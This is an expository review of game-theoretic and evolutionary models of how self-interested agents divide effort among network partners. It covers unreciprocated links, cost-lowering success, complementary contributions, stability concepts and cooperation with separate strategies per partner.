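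The model of Georgiou and colleagues also adds a source of inequality unrelated to luck as the network forms. Radio links get worse with distance, and in the model a better link brings a larger benefit and takes fewer resources to maintain. A device that is close to many others therefore has an advantage before any of them starts to cooperate.

### When one side does all the work

The most unequal division of work is an unreciprocated link. Such links can last among self-interested agents because, as in the snowdrift game, doing all the work may still be better than nothing. The receiver, agent $j$, will leave all the work to agent $i$ as long as

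$$B'(e_{ij})\le C'(T_j),$$

which means that a little help from agent $j$ would bring it no more than it costs. Do and colleagues identify three conditions under which this can be true. They assume that the group contains one cluster, plus some outer agents who invest in others and get no investment back.

**The unreciprocated links are exactly as attractive as the reciprocated ones.** All links in the group then have the same joint investment $s$, and all agents have the same total investment $T$. With $n$ agents and $l$ links, the investments add up to $nT=ls$, so the mean degree is $2l/n=2T/s$. An outer agent divides $T$ among $m$ links, each of which receives $s$ from this agent alone. So $T/s=m$, and the mean degree must be $2m$, an even number. At a mean degree of 2, most of these groups are a ring of reciprocated links with chains of unreciprocated ones attached.

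**The unreciprocated links are less attractive because they already have more investment.** Both kinds of link are above the inflection point, where returns on further investment diminish. The outer agents put more into each link than a reciprocated link receives from both sides together, but they invest less in total than the agents in the cluster. This pattern occurs in groups whose mean degree is above 2 and not an even number, which are typically large.

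**The unreciprocated links are less attractive because they have too little investment.** The outer agent stops investing below the inflection point, where the benefit curve is still fairly flat, and the receiver has better uses for its time. This occurs in groups with a mean degree below 2, which contain no rings and have outer agents attached directly to the cluster. The outer agents can't form chains because an agent in the middle of a chain would have two links below the inflection point, which is unstable.

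A newcomer that joins an existing group can end up in any of these situations. The outcomes below were calculated for this report with the example values, except that the last row uses a higher cost, $\mu=3.2$ instead of 1.5.

| The newcomer joins | Newcomer's investment | Partner's investment in the link | Mean degree of the group | Newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pair | 0.66 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.61 |
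| A triangle | 0.92 | 0 (partner exactly indifferent) | 2 | 1.83 |
| Four agents who all work together | 0.92 | 0 (helping would cost the partner more than it brings) | 2.8 | 1.83 |
| A pair, with higher costs | 0.15 | 0 (too little investment to attract the partner) | 1.33 | 0.04 |

In the second and third rows, the partner gains about 3.10 without doing any work. The newcomer gets 1.83, which it still prefers to the zero it would get on its own. The newcomer's payoff depends on how busy its partner is, because a partner from a pair has time to help but one with three other demanding collaborations doesn't.

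Established agents can also lose their partners' help. In one simulation by Do and colleagues, an agent tries to keep too many links and invests too little in each. Its partners stop investing in them, which sometimes leaves unreciprocated links.

The 2010 paper says that unreciprocated links appeared "only rarely" in its example networks. In 2012, Do and colleagues wrote that such links can make up as many as half of all links in the same model. Both statements can be true because the proportion changes a great deal with the mean degree, but the second is the better guide to the model as a whole.

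Do and colleagues also derived the first condition from an observation in their simulations that all outer agents in a group have the same total investment. They couldn't prove that this follows from the requirement that the network be stable.

### When success lowers costs

In reality, a successful agent often has more resources than others. A researcher with many publications may get money for an assistant, and a profitable firm may pay less interest on its loans. Do and colleagues wanted to know whether such agents would do more of the work in their existing collaborations or start new ones. In their 2012 variant, an agent's payoff is

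$$P_i=\beta_i-\frac{C(T_i)}{R(\beta_i)},\qquad \beta_i=\sum_{j\ne i}B(s_{ij}).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the agent's total benefit, and $R$ grows with this benefit and reduces the cost. The simulations use $R=1+\nu\beta_i$, where $\nu$ determines how strongly this benefit lowers the cost. With $\nu=0.1$, for instance, a total benefit of 10 halves the cost of any given effort.

To find the steady state, suppose agent $i$ invests slightly more in one link. Three things change. Its benefit rises at the rate $B'$. Its cost rises at the rate $C'/R$, because it is working more. But the higher benefit also increases $R$, which makes all its work cheaper and saves it $CR'B'/R^2$. In a steady state, these effects cancel out for every positive investment:

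$$B'-\frac{C'}{R}+\frac{C R' B'}{R^2}=0.$$

Collecting the terms with $B'$ gives

$$B'=\frac{C'R}{R^2+CR'}.$$

Every term on the right-hand side is a property of the agent, so it is the same for all the agent's links. Both partners in a reciprocated link also have the same marginal benefit $B'$, so $B'$ must be equal throughout a cluster, as in the original model. Do and colleagues found no links below the inflection point in their simulations, so all links in a cluster also have the same joint investment.

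The total investments are no longer all equal. An agent with more links has a higher benefit and so a higher $R$, which lowers the right-hand side. To bring it back up to the common value of $B'$, the agent has to invest more. This holds whenever $CR'<R^2$, and every agent with a positive payoff meets this condition under the quadratic cost and the $R$ used in the simulations. Agents with the same number of links have the same $R$ and therefore the same total investment.

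The 2012 paper gives a different formula here, $B'=\frac{R}{R^2+R'}\cdot\frac{C'}{C}$, which doesn't follow from the line before it. With the functions used in the simulations, this formula would mean that agents with more links work less. In the simulations they work more, which agrees with the formula derived above, so the error doesn't affect the paper's main conclusions.

In the original model of the three-agent chain, the middle agent contributes a third of the investment in each of its links. A new calculation with the example values and $\nu=0.1$ gives the middle agent a total investment of 0.82 and each end agent 0.65, which raises the middle agent's share of each link to about 39 per cent. The payoffs are 6.17 for the middle agent and 2.91 for each end agent. All three do better than in the original model, and the gap between the middle agent and each end agent stays at about 3.27.

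Do and colleagues conclude that for any given pattern of links, the work is shared more fairly when success lowers costs. They saw no unreciprocated links in many simulations with a wide range of parameters, though simulations can't rule such links out completely. This is probably because well-connected agents, who are too busy to help in the original model, now have lower marginal costs.

However, the pattern of links changes. In 1,000 simulated networks of 100 agents, the number of links per agent varied considerably more than in the original model with the same mean degree. Well-connected agents use part of their savings to take on more partners, which widens the payoff gaps. In the chain, the payoff gap hardly changed while the pattern was fixed, which suggests that the extra links matter more here than the lower costs.

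Do's doctoral thesis, *Self-organization in continuous adaptive networks* (2011), gives a less favourable account of the same variant. Do writes that the higher investments of well-connected agents surprisingly "do not lead to fairer interactions" with poorly connected ones, because most of the extra effort goes into new links. The later paper compares groups with the same pattern of links, while the thesis appears to describe whole networks in which the patterns have changed. If so, the two accounts are compatible, because a well-connected agent does a larger share of the work as long as it keeps the same partners, but may do no more for each of them once it has used its advantage to add more. Do adds that with a moderate reduction in costs, the number of links per agent still varies less than in a random graph.

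## What changes when both partners must contribute?

In the 2010 model, an hour from one co-author is as good as an hour from the other, so a newcomer can write a whole paper for a partner who does nothing. But if a paper needs both the researcher's laboratory and her colleague's statistics, neither can finish it alone. Economists call two contributions *substitutes* if one can replace the other, and *complements* if each makes the other more productive. Baumann (2021), in *A model of weighted network formation*, worked out which networks self-interested agents form when contributions are complements. Unreciprocated links disappear, but agents who work together no longer always do the same total amount of work.

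Each agent in the model has the same fixed amount of time $H$, and can keep some of it for private use. If agent $i$ keeps $z_i$, its payoff is

$$P_i=\sum_{j\ne i} a\,v(e_{ij},e_{ji})+f(z_i),\qquad z_i+\sum_{j\ne i}e_{ij}=H.$$

Here $v$ is the value of a link to agent $i$, and $a$ determines how much links matter compared with private time. The value of private time, $f$, rises more slowly the more private time an agent has. An agent with little private time left therefore loses more by giving up another hour, much as marginal cost rises with total investment in the 2010 model.

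A link is worth nothing if either partner puts in nothing. An extra hour from one partner makes an extra hour from the other more valuable, but if only one partner keeps adding hours, each extra hour adds less value than the last. Doubling both contributions doubles the value. The function $v=\sqrt{xy}$ has all these properties. For example, contributions of 1 and 4 hours are worth 2, contributions of 2 and 8 are worth 4, and contributions of 5 and 0 are worth nothing. The value curve is not S-shaped, so a collaboration has no inflection point to get past.

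### Why only two kinds of network are possible

Take any Nash equilibrium in which chains of links connect all the agents. Baumann's proof has four steps.

1. An hour given to a partner who gives nothing back is wasted, because the agent could have used it privately. Both partners therefore invest in every link.
2. An agent's last bit of time must be worth the same wherever it goes. So $a\,v_1(e_{ij},e_{ji})=f'(z_i)$ for each of agent $i$'s links, where $v_1$ is the slope of $v$ in the agent's own investment. The right-hand side is the same for all these links, so $v_1$ must be too.
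3. Because doubling both contributions doubles $v$, the slope $v_1$ depends only on the ratio $e_{ij}/e_{ji}$, and it falls as this ratio rises. Agent $i$ must therefore have the same ratio, $q_i$, on all its links. If the researcher gives one co-author 1.25 times what he gives her, she does the same with every other co-author.
4. Her co-author's ratio on their link is $1/q_i$, and by step 3 he has this ratio on all his links. His other partners then have the ratio $q_i$ again. Along any chain of links, the ratio alternates between these two values.

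If the ratio is 1, both partners invest equally in every link, and Baumann calls the equilibrium *reciprocal*. Otherwise there are two classes of agents, with links only between the classes. *Concentrated* agents invest more in each link than their *diversified* partners do.

An agent's ratio also determines its private time (by step 2) and its payoff, with a higher ratio meaning a lower payoff. In a reciprocal equilibrium, all agents therefore have the same payoff, however many links they have. One of Baumann's examples has two agents with three links and three agents with two. Their investments in individual links range from 1/6 to 2/3, but every agent has a payoff of 2. In the 2010 model, agents with more links had higher payoffs.

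The pattern of links alone is enough to identify the kind of equilibrium. The agents in a triangle can't alternate between two classes, so any equilibrium network that contains one must be reciprocal. A connected network of more than two agents can't be a reciprocal equilibrium if one agent has only one link, because that agent's partner would have to match everything it gives and would have nothing left for anyone else. A triangle with a fourth agent linked to one corner therefore can't be an equilibrium.

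Baumann finds some support for the theory in Wang and colleagues' 2013 analysis of mobile-phone calls, where the two people on 72 per cent of links called each other with significantly different probabilities. The support is weak because friendship networks usually contain many triangles, and in the model a single triangle forces equal investment throughout a connected network. Calls are also an imperfect measure of investment, since a call takes both people's time whoever dials. Baumann adds that the exact results depend on agents being identical. In later work by Alan Griffith, many of the equilibrium patterns disappear if agents' characteristics vary continuously.

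### A researcher with two co-authors

Suppose the researcher writes one paper with each of two co-authors, who don't work with each other. Let $v=\sqrt{xy}$, $f=\sqrt{z}$, $a=1$ and $H=2$, which is a case of Baumann's own example. The condition in step 2 becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{e_{ji}}{e_{ij}}}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{z_i}},$$

so $z_i=q_i$: each agent's private time equals its ratio. The co-authors are concentrated, with a ratio $q$ above 1. Each keeps $q$ and gives the researcher $2-q$. She keeps $1/q$ and gives each of them half of the rest. The co-author's contribution must be $q$ times hers:

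$$2-q=q\cdot\frac{2-1/q}{2},$$

which gives $q=5/4$. Each co-author puts 0.75 into his paper and the researcher puts in 0.6. She still works more in total, 1.2 compared with 0.75, and has the higher payoff, 2.24 compared with 1.79. In the 2010 model, all three had the same total.

The same calculation works for a star with any number of partners.

| Partners of the central agent | Centre's total investment | Each partner's total investment | Centre's payoff | Payoff of each partner |
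|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 2.45 | 1.63 |

With four partners, the centre's payoff is 1.5 times a partner's, and with these functions the ratio stays below two however many partners there are. In the 2010 example, the ratio was about five. When contributions are complements, a central agent can't leave most of the work to its partners, because their hours are worth little without its own.

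When one partner withdraws, the other also invests less, whereas in the 2010 model the partner in a well-developed collaboration worked more to make up for the loss. In an isolated pair, for example, each agent invests 1. If one cuts its investment to 0.8 and keeps it there, the other cuts its own to about 0.89. The investments don't keep falling, and both return to 1 once the first agent is free to adjust.

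### Starting together

The empty network, in which all agents keep their time for themselves, is always an equilibrium. In the example, each agent's payoff is 1.41 in the empty network, compared with 2 in any reciprocal equilibrium. No agent can do better by acting alone, however much time it invests, because unmatched investment is worth nothing. In the 2010 model, by contrast, an agent without links always gains by starting a collaboration.

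Two agents must start investing in each other at the same time, but their first investments can be small. If both invest the same tiny amount, a little more effort brings each agent 0.5 per unit, which is more than the 0.35 per unit it gives up in private time. Both investments then grow under the payoff-climbing rule.

The researcher's two co-authors are in a similar position. Neither gains by being the only one to invest in a joint paper, so the chain is a Nash equilibrium. But if both invest a little, each gets 0.5 per additional unit and gives up only 0.45 elsewhere, so both keep investing more. In the 2010 model, by contrast, the chain withstood small changes in investment but not a large one by a single agent.

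With $v=\sqrt{xy}$, both partners get the same value from their link, so this game also has a potential. At each of its maxima, the two partners in every link invest equally and all agents get the same payoff. The potential has no lower peaks where agents could get stuck, because neither $v$ nor $f$ has the upward-bending lower part of an S-shape. The payoff-climbing rule should therefore lead to equal payoffs if every agent starts by giving at least a little to every other. This calculation for the example is not one of Baumann's results, but it suggests that the lasting inequality in the 2010 networks depends on the S-shaped benefit.

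### What two agents can gain together

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains that one agent can make alone. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) introduced a test that also covers links two agents could add together. Links in its model are either present or absent, and both agents must agree to form one, but either can cut it. A network is *pairwise stable* if no agent gains by cutting a link, and no two unlinked agents could add a link that benefits one of them without harming the other.

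In *Communication networks with endogenous link strength*, Bloch and Dutta (2008) used a stricter stability test for networks whose agents can adjust their investments. A network is *strongly pairwise stable* if it is a Nash equilibrium and no two agents could both gain by changing their investments together.

No network in Baumann's model passes this stricter test because, as in the 2010 model, agents invest too little. In a triangle with the example values, each agent keeps 1 unit of time for itself and invests 0.5 in each link. An agent that alone moves another 0.1 from private time into one link loses about 0.004. If both partners do this, each gains about 0.049. The total payoff is highest when everyone keeps only 0.25, which raises each agent's payoff from 2 to 2.25. Baumann proves that the most efficient networks have the same patterns of links as reciprocal equilibria in which nobody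 is isolated, but with higher investments.

The agents in the triangle would need some way to enforce such an agreement, because once both have invested the extra 0.1, either can gain by taking some of it back. Once the two co-authors in the chain have both started investing, each wants to invest more, so they don't need enforcement. Both networks fail the stricter test, but only the chain would break down without an enforced agreement. So although every equilibrium fails the test, some may still last.

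Agents can also have too many links. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, researchers divide all their time equally among their papers. If two researchers have $n_i$ and $n_j$ papers, their joint paper is worth $1/n_i+1/n_j+1/(n_in_j)$ to each. Four researchers in two separate pairs get 3 each. If two from different pairs start a paper together, each of them gets 3.25. Their old co-authors, who have no say in the new paper, drop to 2 because their partners have less time for them. The only pairwise stable network has all four working with one another, with a payoff of 2.33 each.

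In *Friends Are Thieves of Time* (Tenev, 2020), agents also have no private time, but they give more to partners who have fewer links. A link is again worth $\sqrt{xy}$. The pairwise stable networks in this model come close to the highest possible total payoff. Tenev argues that this is because a new link makes the two agents less attractive to others, so they bear part of the loss they impose. However, the agents follow a rule of thumb and might do better if they could choose each investment freely.

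### Benefits from a partner's partners

So far, agents have benefited only from their direct partners. In Bloch and Dutta's model, they also benefit from their partners' partners, as people do when news reaches them through friends. Each agent must divide all of a fixed amount $X$ among its links. The strength of a link lies between 0 and 1 and is the sum of what the two partners' investments contribute, so one partner's investment can substitute for the other's. An indirect connection is worth the product of the link strengths along the most reliable path. For example, two links of strength 0.5 give a connection worth 0.25.

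With these assumptions, the most efficient network is a star. If returns to investment in a link increase, the only Nash equilibrium is a star in which the centre gives everything to one partner, although spreading it might be better for the group. If returns are constant, only stars can be strongly pairwise stable, and some are if

$$X\ge\frac{(n-1)^2}{n(n^2-3n+3)}$$

for $n$ agents. The most efficient star, in which the centre gives the same to each partner, then passes the test too. For four agents the threshold is about 0.32, and it falls as the group grows.

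Bloch and Dutta also examined a version with *perfect complements*, in which the strength of a link equals the smaller of the two investments. Stars do badly because the centre can match only a small part of what each partner offers. For three to seven agents, the most efficient network is a ring in which each agent splits its investment equally between its two neighbours, and it is strongly pairwise stable. The total payoffs below are for four agents with $X=0.4$ and constant returns.

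| Strength of a link | Star | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two investments | 4.91 | 3.84 |
| Smaller of the two investments | 0.91 | 1.76 |

In the first row, direct benefits add up to 3.2 in both networks. The star does better only because its indirect connections are stronger and more numerous. In the second row, the outer agents in the star waste two thirds of what they invest.

*Network Formation with Endogenous Link Strength and Decreasing Returns to Investment* (2016) finds that when returns diminish, a network in which everyone invests equally in everyone else can have a higher total payoff than a star. But such a network is not necessarily stable.

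### Which results depend on the assumptions

| Model | Contributions | Total investment | Benefits | Stable networks or equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | Substitutes | Free, at a rising cost | Direct | Many patterns, with equal totals in a cluster and higher payoffs for agents with more links |
| Baumann | Complements | Free up to a limit | Direct | Equal payoffs, or two classes of agents |
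| Bloch and Dutta, main model | Substitutes | Fixed | Direct and indirect | Stars |
| Bloch and Dutta, second version | Perfect complements | Fixed | Direct and indirect | A ring, possibly among others |

Most rows differ in more than one assumption, so the table can't show the effect of each one separately. The comparison within Bloch and Dutta's work comes closest to isolating one. There, changing the partners' investments from substitutes to perfect complements turns the most efficient small network from a star into a ring. *Link investment substitutability* (Ding, 2022) covers the range between such cases with a single formula. In a model of agents who provide a public good, Ding also finds that the equilibria depend strongly on how well one partner's investment can replace the other's.

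The researcher and her two co-authors show that agents no longer all invest the same total when partners' investments are complements. If each agent's total is fixed, equal totals are assumed. Agents can underinvest only if they can hold something back. When they can't, as in Bloch and Dutta's main model, the most efficient network can be stable. A link in which only one partner invests can last only if that partner's work is useful without the other's.

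The advantage of being at the centre of a star is more robust. Under all four sets of assumptions, a central agent with at least two partners gets a higher payoff than its partners do, although the size of the advantage varies widely and the star isn't always stable.

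## Does natural selection favour treating partners differently?

Natural selection can produce generous and stingy individuals in the same population even if each treats all its partners alike. Michael Doebeli, Christoph Hauert and Timothy Killingback showed this in 2004 with the continuous snowdrift game. In their model, an individual inherits one level of investment and uses it with everyone it meets. The population evolves towards an intermediate level and may then split into high and low investors, a process biologists call *evolutionary branching*.

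### How a population splits

Suppose almost everyone invests $x$ and a rare mutant invests $y$. The mutant mostly meets individuals who invest $x$, so its payoff is $B(x+y)-C(y)$. Slightly more generous mutants do better than the rest if $B'(2x)>C'(x)$, and slightly less generous ones do better if $B'(2x)<C'(x)$. The population can therefore settle only at a level $x^*$ where $B'(2x^*)=C'(x^*)$. Two identical agents following the payoff-climbing rule would stop at the same level.

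Selection doesn't necessarily stop there. The population approaches $x^*$ and then splits if

$$2B''(2x^*)<C''(x^*)<B''(2x^*).$$

If the first inequality holds, a population that drifts away from $x^*$ together will return to it. If the second holds, then once everyone invests $x^*$, mutants that invest either more or less do better than the rest. Both inequalities can hold only if the benefit and cost curves level off, with the cost curve bending more sharply, so each further unit of investment must cost less than the one before. In the 2010 model of Do and colleagues, each further unit costs more, and with such costs this game wouldn't produce a split.

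For example, let $B(s)=6s-1.4s^2$ and $C(x)=4.56x-1.6x^2$, with investments between 0 and 1. Selection leads to $x^*=0.6$, where everyone gets a payoff of 3.024. A mutant that invests 0.5 or 0.7 gets 3.026, and the advantage grows with the distance from 0.6. Eventually about 59 per cent of the population invest 1 and the others invest nothing. Both types get 2.69, 11 per cent less than everyone got before the split.

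They do worse partly because 17 per cent of meetings are between two individuals who invest nothing. If one member of every pair invested 1 and the other nothing, the investor would get 1.64 and its partner 4.60, an average of 3.12, and neither could gain by changing its own investment. An individual could then invest with some partners and not with others. Selection on a single level of investment can't produce this arrangement, because each individual invests the same amount with every partner.

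### The benchmark for fixed networks

Most evolutionary models of cooperation in networks use the prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator pays $c$ to give a neighbour $b$. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that natural selection favours cooperation on a fixed network if

$$\frac{b}{c}>k,$$

where $k$ is the average number of neighbours. Each individual either helps all its neighbours or none. The rule assumes that the game has only a small effect on reproduction and that the network is much larger than any individual's neighbourhood.

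In the case that is easiest to follow, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators tend to have cooperators around them. Not counting the individual that died, a cooperator beside the empty place has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector beside it. This extra neighbour is worth $b$ to the cooperator, but helping all $k$ neighbours costs it $kc$. Cooperators therefore have the advantage if $b>kc$.

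Ohtsuki and colleagues studied three such update rules and found that the order of events matters a great deal. If an individual first reproduces and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, cooperators compete with the defectors next to them, who receive $b$ from those same cooperators. This cancels the value of the extra cooperating neighbour and leaves only the cost, so selection never favours cooperation.

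Even with the more favourable order, the rule is hard to satisfy in well-connected populations. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, cite averages of 4 co-authors in mathematics, 9 in physics and 15 in biology. Under the rule, the benefit to a biologist's co-author would have to be more than fifteen times what the biologist gives up by helping.

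The average also leaves out differences between individuals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, found that a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population if it has more neighbours. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, studied networks whose links vary in strength but add up to the same total for each individual. An "effective degree" replaces the number of neighbours in these networks. Someone with ten partners who spends most of her time with two of them has an effective degree below ten. But the strengths are fixed in advance, and each individual still either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone.

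### A separate strategy for each link

Su, Li and colleagues (2016) dropped this last restriction in *Interactive diversity promotes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*. They use *interactive diversity* to mean an individual's ability to cooperate with some neighbours while defecting against others. In their model, an agent updates its behaviour towards each neighbour separately. For each update, it picks one of its neighbours at random, who may not be the one the behaviour is directed at. If the neighbour it picked has a higher payoff, the agent may copy what that neighbour did to it, and the greater the difference in payoff, the more likely it is to copy.

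Su and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 agents with four neighbours on average, and a group of 200 agents who all play with one another. In the group of 200, defection always takes over the prisoner's dilemma if each agent uses the same strategy with everyone. When agents could use a different strategy with each partner, cooperation survived over a wide range of payoffs. Cooperation also did better in the prisoner's dilemma on most of the networks. Su and colleagues attribute this to clusters of cooperators whose outer members cooperate with agents inside the cluster and defect against those outside, so they don't have to let outsiders exploit them.

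In the snowdrift game on regular, random and small-world networks, however, cooperation fell slightly. The best response in this game is to do the opposite of what the partner does. Agents with a separate strategy for each partner can settle into opposite roles on each link, so both agents cooperate in fewer pairs.

Cooperation also fell in mild versions of the prisoner's dilemma on networks with a few very well-connected agents, or hubs. When each agent has a single strategy, a defecting hub's neighbours learn to defect too, so the hub loses the benefits of their cooperation and eventually switches to cooperating. A hub with separate strategies for different neighbours can defect against some and maintain mutual cooperation with others. It still earns more than the agents around it, so its defection persists.

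Su and colleagues analysed this in a small network with two hubs, which have 59 and 39 outer neighbours and share ten. If the larger hub starts as a defector, separate strategies increase cooperation when $b/c$ is below about 6 and reduce it above that. At a ratio of about 2.1, for instance, cooperation dies out with single strategies but survives with separate ones. Treating partners differently therefore helps most when $b/c$ is low, which is when cooperation is otherwise hardest to sustain.

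More recently, *Interactive diversity promotes cooperation in multi-games* (2025) extended the idea to populations whose members play different games.

### Lasting swings between cooperation and defection

Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues simulated a similar model, also with 1,000 agents and an average of four neighbours, and found that the population may never settle down. In each round, an agent checks whether its most successful neighbour cooperated with it or defected. On every link where the agent acts differently, it switches to that neighbour's behaviour with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta g/\alpha})$, the same formula as in introspection dynamics. Here $\Delta g$ is the neighbour's payoff minus the agent's own, divided by $b$, and $\alpha$ determines how random the switching is. At $\alpha=0.048$, an agent whose best neighbour earns $0.1b$ more switches on 89 per cent of these links. If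 the two earn the same, the agent switches on half of them.

The table describes three examples from networks with hubs.

| $b/c$ | $\alpha$ | What happens to cooperation | How an agent treats its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.048 | Defection takes over | All alike |
| 5 | 0.048 | Cooperation and defection take turns as the majority | Differently, with frequent changes |
| 36 | 0.03 | Cooperation takes over after early fluctuations | Differently at first, then all alike |

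Full defection gives way to the other outcomes at a ratio of about 4, close to the benchmark for a network with four neighbours per agent. The swings in the second row continued for as long as a million rounds. They help cooperation where it would otherwise have died out and hurt it where it would otherwise have prevailed.

Agents in this model continue to treat their neighbours differently only while the level of cooperation in the population fluctuates. When cooperation takes over, the agents end up helping all their neighbours, and their behaviour no longer shows that they have a separate strategy for each one. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues think these strategies still matter, because the population would have developed quite differently without them.

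The three outcomes also appeared in networks of 100 and 5,000 agents, and in random networks without pronounced hubs, where the swings were weaker. More neighbours made the swings stronger. Doubling the average number of neighbours to eight moved the boundaries between the outcomes to higher values of $b/c$, but by less than the benchmark would suggest.

### How much depends on the copying rule?

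In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent always gets a higher payoff by investing less, so the payoff-climbing rule would reduce every investment to zero, whether or not agents could treat partners differently. An agent that applied the introspection rule of Couto and colleagues to each link separately would cooperate only 12 per cent of the time with $c=1$ and $\beta=2$. The cooperation that Su, Sendiña-Nadal and their colleagues found must therefore come from how agents copy each other.

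Both copying rules resemble reciprocity, since agents do to others what someone did to them, but that someone is often a third party. Su and colleagues attribute the success of cooperation in the group of 200 to agents being able to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Under their rule, however, an agent in this group that is reconsidering how to treat a partner has only a 1 in 199 chance of picking that same partner to copy, compared with 1 in 4 when it has four neighbours. Their explanation is plausible for the sparse networks, but direct reciprocity can play only a small part in the group of 200.

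The rule of Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues works against treating partners differently. In any one round, an agent can copy only its most successful neighbour's behaviour, whichever link it is updating. Differences between its links survive only because some links fail to switch or because another neighbour later becomes the most successful.

Both groups varied their rules. Su and colleagues let agents update one at a time, or reconsider only a quarter of their links in each round, and got similar results. When they also let agents in the small two-hub network occasionally copy less successful neighbours, the population reached different final states, but the average level of cooperation remained consistent with the earlier results. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues calculated a different switching probability for each link and again found the three outcomes. In all these variants, agents still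 copy what others did to them.

Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues ran a more serious test in which some agents did not imitate others. Instead, these agents compared their average payoff on links where they cooperated with their average on links where they defected, and tended to adopt whichever behaviour had the higher average everywhere. Little changed when they made up 5 or 10 per cent of the population. At 50 per cent, full cooperation disappeared, although cooperation and defection could still coexist. This suggests that full cooperation depends on most agents imitating others, although Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues call their results remarkably robust.

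The replacement rule is rather odd, because an agent can mistake the quality of its partners for the effect of its own behaviour. If $b=3$ and $c=2$, an agent that cooperates with two cooperators and defects against two defectors gets 1 on each of the first two links and 0 on each of the others. It concludes that cooperation is the better strategy and starts to help the defectors as well, which loses it 2 per link. In a 2009 model, Wardil and da Silva used a more selective rule, under which agents could change their behaviour on the link that brought them the least. This works as a punishment for a bad partner, and it also promoted cooperation.

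It is doubtful whether any of these results apply to natural selection in the strict sense. An offspring that inherited its mother's list of whom to help would have little use for it unless it also inherited her partners. The models make more sense as descriptions of imitation within a lifetime. Neither paper tests agents that have a separate strategy for each partner against agents that don't, so the comparisons show what happens when a whole population has this ability, not whether it would spread from a few individuals. Su and colleagues mention that remembering a separate strategy for each neighbour could be costly, but their model doesn't include this cost.

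### When one relationship affects another

Natural selection could more easily act on a rule that works with any partner, such as tit-for-tat. An individual inherits the rule and applies it to each partner based on their past interactions, so it must remember who did what. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when these memories get mixed up.

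A player in their model cooperates with probability $p$ if the partner cooperated last time and with probability $q$ if the partner defected. The player uses the same $p$ and $q$ with everyone but keeps a separate record for each partner. The crosstalk rate $\gamma$ is the probability that, just before an interaction, the player's record for the current partner is replaced by its record for the previous partner. For example, if Charlie has just defected against Bob, Bob may now defect against Alice, who has always helped him. The mathematics is the same whether Bob has confused Alice with Charlie or is deliberately passing on the treatment he received.

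With crosstalk, tit-for-tat ($p=1$, $q=0$) can't sustain cooperation if even one player always defects. Reiter and colleagues placed one such player among 24 tit-for-tat players on a five-by-five grid, and eventually everyone defected. The same happens on any network and at any crosstalk rate above zero, although it takes longer if crosstalk is rare. Tit-for-tat players only pass on what they have received. Crosstalk can spread cooperation as well as defection, but the defector keeps adding defections and never responds to cooperation, so full defection is the only state that can last.

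*Generous tit-for-tat* always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a fraction $q$ of defections. With $q=1/3$ on the same grid, only the players close to the defector had lower payoffs.

These players can tolerate more crosstalk when they have fewer partners, mainly because fewer of the mix-ups are between different partners. With 16 players, $b=3$ and $c=1$, the forgiving players did better on average than a lone defector at crosstalk rates of up to 0.85 if they were arranged in a circle, and up to 0.41 if everyone played with everyone. On the circle, each player has only two partners, so the previous partner is also the current one half the time and the mix-up does no harm. When everyone plays with everyone, this happens only one time in 15. If we count only mix-ups between different partners, the tolerated rates are about 0.43 and 0.38.

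Forgiveness can stop defection from spreading, but it also rewards the defector. Without crosstalk, these 15 cooperators could forgive up to about 61 per cent of defections before the defector did better than they did, however many partners each of them had. Reiter and colleagues found that this limit falls as crosstalk increases. The level of forgiveness that gives cooperators the largest relative advantage over the defector first rises with crosstalk and then falls. A little forgiveness is enough to contain defection while crosstalk is rare, but once crosstalk is common, defection spreads anyway, and the cooperators do better to forgive less and keep the defector's payoff low.

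Crosstalk also has an advantage. If all players are forgiving and one defects by mistake, the group returns to full cooperation faster with crosstalk, because records change more often and every change is another opportunity to forgive.

Reiter and colleagues then let rules compete, and successful ones spread through imitation. A model with births and deaths gave the same results. This is better evidence on whether selection favours treating partners differently, because rules that ignore a partner's behaviour ($p=q$) compete with rules that respond to it. Most of the time, the population either defected almost always or used a version of generous tit-for-tat. At a crosstalk rate of 0.5 and with $b/c=10$, the generous rules evolved on a circle and a grid, but not when everyone played with everyone.

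Selection can therefore favour a rule that treats partners differently if individuals have few partners or keep them reasonably separate in memory. Players who all use generous tit-for-tat cooperate with one another, so the difference in treatment appears only when someone defects. These simulations fixed the crosstalk rate, so they don't show whether selection would also improve an individual's ability to tell its partners apart. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, from 2025, notes that most work on reciprocity still assumes that individuals play one game at a time or treat each game as independent.

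### Leaving a bad partner

Individuals who can't treat partners differently may still be able to leave them. In the model of Santos and colleagues, each agent either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them, but it can replace a neighbour who defects with one of that neighbour's other neighbours. If only one of them wants to keep the link, the one with the higher payoff is more likely to get its way. The effect of payoffs is weak, though. A cooperator that earns 30 points less than a defector can still leave it 46 per cent of the time.

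Santos and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 30 neighbours each and a $b/c$ of 2, far below the benchmark of 30. Defectors took over when links were fixed. Cooperators eliminated the defectors once agents changed their links about four times as often as their strategies. Agents needed to change their links faster when they had more neighbours, and when payoffs had a stronger influence on whom they copied and which links they kept.

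The networks became most unequal around this critical speed. The few remaining cooperators attracted links from everyone and became hubs, which helped cooperation spread again. At higher speeds, more cooperators survived and competed for links, so inequality decreased.

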